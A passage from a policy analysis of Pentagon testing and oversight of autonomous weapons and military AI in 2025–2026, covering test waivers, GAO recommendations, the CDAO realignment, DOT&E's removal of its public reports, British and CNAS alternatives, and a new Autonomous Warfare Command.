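Hegseth explained the broader policy in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument for this is serious, because troops who wait years for a new weapon must fight with an older one, and the enemy may change before testing ends. A test can also finish too late to have much effect on what the armed forces buy, as happened with the F-35. After the YFQ-42A crash, the Air Force likewise defended taking risks with prototypes to reduce them in combat.

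Cutting tests can shift risk to combat instead of reducing it. Suppose 20 of every 100 new weapons have a serious hidden fault. If thorough testing finds 80% of these faults, four faulty weapons reach the troops. If reduced testing finds only 40%, 12 do. The benefits of faster delivery would have to justify eight more faulty weapons, and commanders would not know which weapons were faulty.

Testing can be fast and thorough if it starts early and continues through development. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition strategies, gather regular input from users and test in repeated cycles with digital twins, which are virtual copies that engineers update to match the real system. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Engineers could also run adversarial searches on an up-to-date digital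 twin, provided they had validated it.

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026 created a board that can waive test requirements and other rules that do not come from statute. The strategy's reasoning is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than deploying imperfectly aligned AI. The board cannot waive operational tests for major weapons, because federal law requires them. Directive 3000.09's requirement for testing against adaptive adversaries has less protection, because the directive is departmental policy.

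A waiver could be reasonable for a low-risk tool or for a test that duplicates another. The board could limit the danger by recording which test it waived, why, and what remains unknown as a result. A commander could then avoid using the weapon in untested conditions.

### AI oversight and the end of public reports

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Feinberg also made the Pentagon's AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering, to unify AI work and deliver capabilities faster. Under the 2023 directive, the office, headed by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* calls the move "an effective demotion".

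Putting AI developers and testers closer together could help them fix faults quickly. But one under secretary now supervises the AI office, oversees developmental testing and helps decide whether an autonomous weapon enters formal development. This makes DOT&E's separate judgement more important, but DOT&E now has fewer people to provide it.

A second watchdog report, published by GAO in October 2026, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects GAO surveyed included systems for recognising targets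 and detecting camouflaged objects, so the problem extends beyond office software.

In August 2026 DOT&E also removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The reports had been the easiest way for outsiders to check the office's work. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation from Hegseth in a letter that cites GAO's findings on the staff cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The two Democrats argue that public annual reports are a key part of the office's duty to be open about whether weapons are safe and effective.

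Secrecy is sometimes justified because a detailed account of how to defeat a weapon would help an enemy. DOT&E could keep those details in classified assessments, as it did with the F-35, and publish a summary. Its earlier public reports on the P-8A and the F-35's simulator disclosed serious problems without explaining how to carry out an attack. Without such summaries, legislators who lack access to classified reports will find it harder to tell whether a weapon passed because it was robust or because its test was easy.

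### Alternatives from Britain and a think tank

Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, while Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. JSP 936 would therefore cover an AI planning assistant, which Directive 3000.09 would not. It also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. Such a broad directive still needs detailed test methods for each kind of system, because a language model that advises a headquarters and a drone that avoids missiles need very different adversaries.

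The practices CNAS recommended in 2025 focus more on how test teams work. Its proposal for common, validated simulation tools would help small programmes that cannot build their own range, and its call to involve testers early is similar to GAO's. Both ideas can work without a new definition of autonomy, but they require experienced staff to maintain the shared threat models and notice when a programme uses them outside the conditions in which they are valid.

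### A new command with its own drones

The Pentagon is preparing to buy and use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Officials planned to talk to Congress by the end of 2026 about the command's proposed powers to acquire equipment.

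Directive 3000.09 applies to every Pentagon organisation, so it would cover the new command. But the 2023 text assigns the detailed duties of designing and testing autonomous weapons to the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command. Other combatant commands are mainly responsible for using the weapons properly. If the new command acquires its own drones, the overdue update will need to specify who must test them and who provides the adversary.
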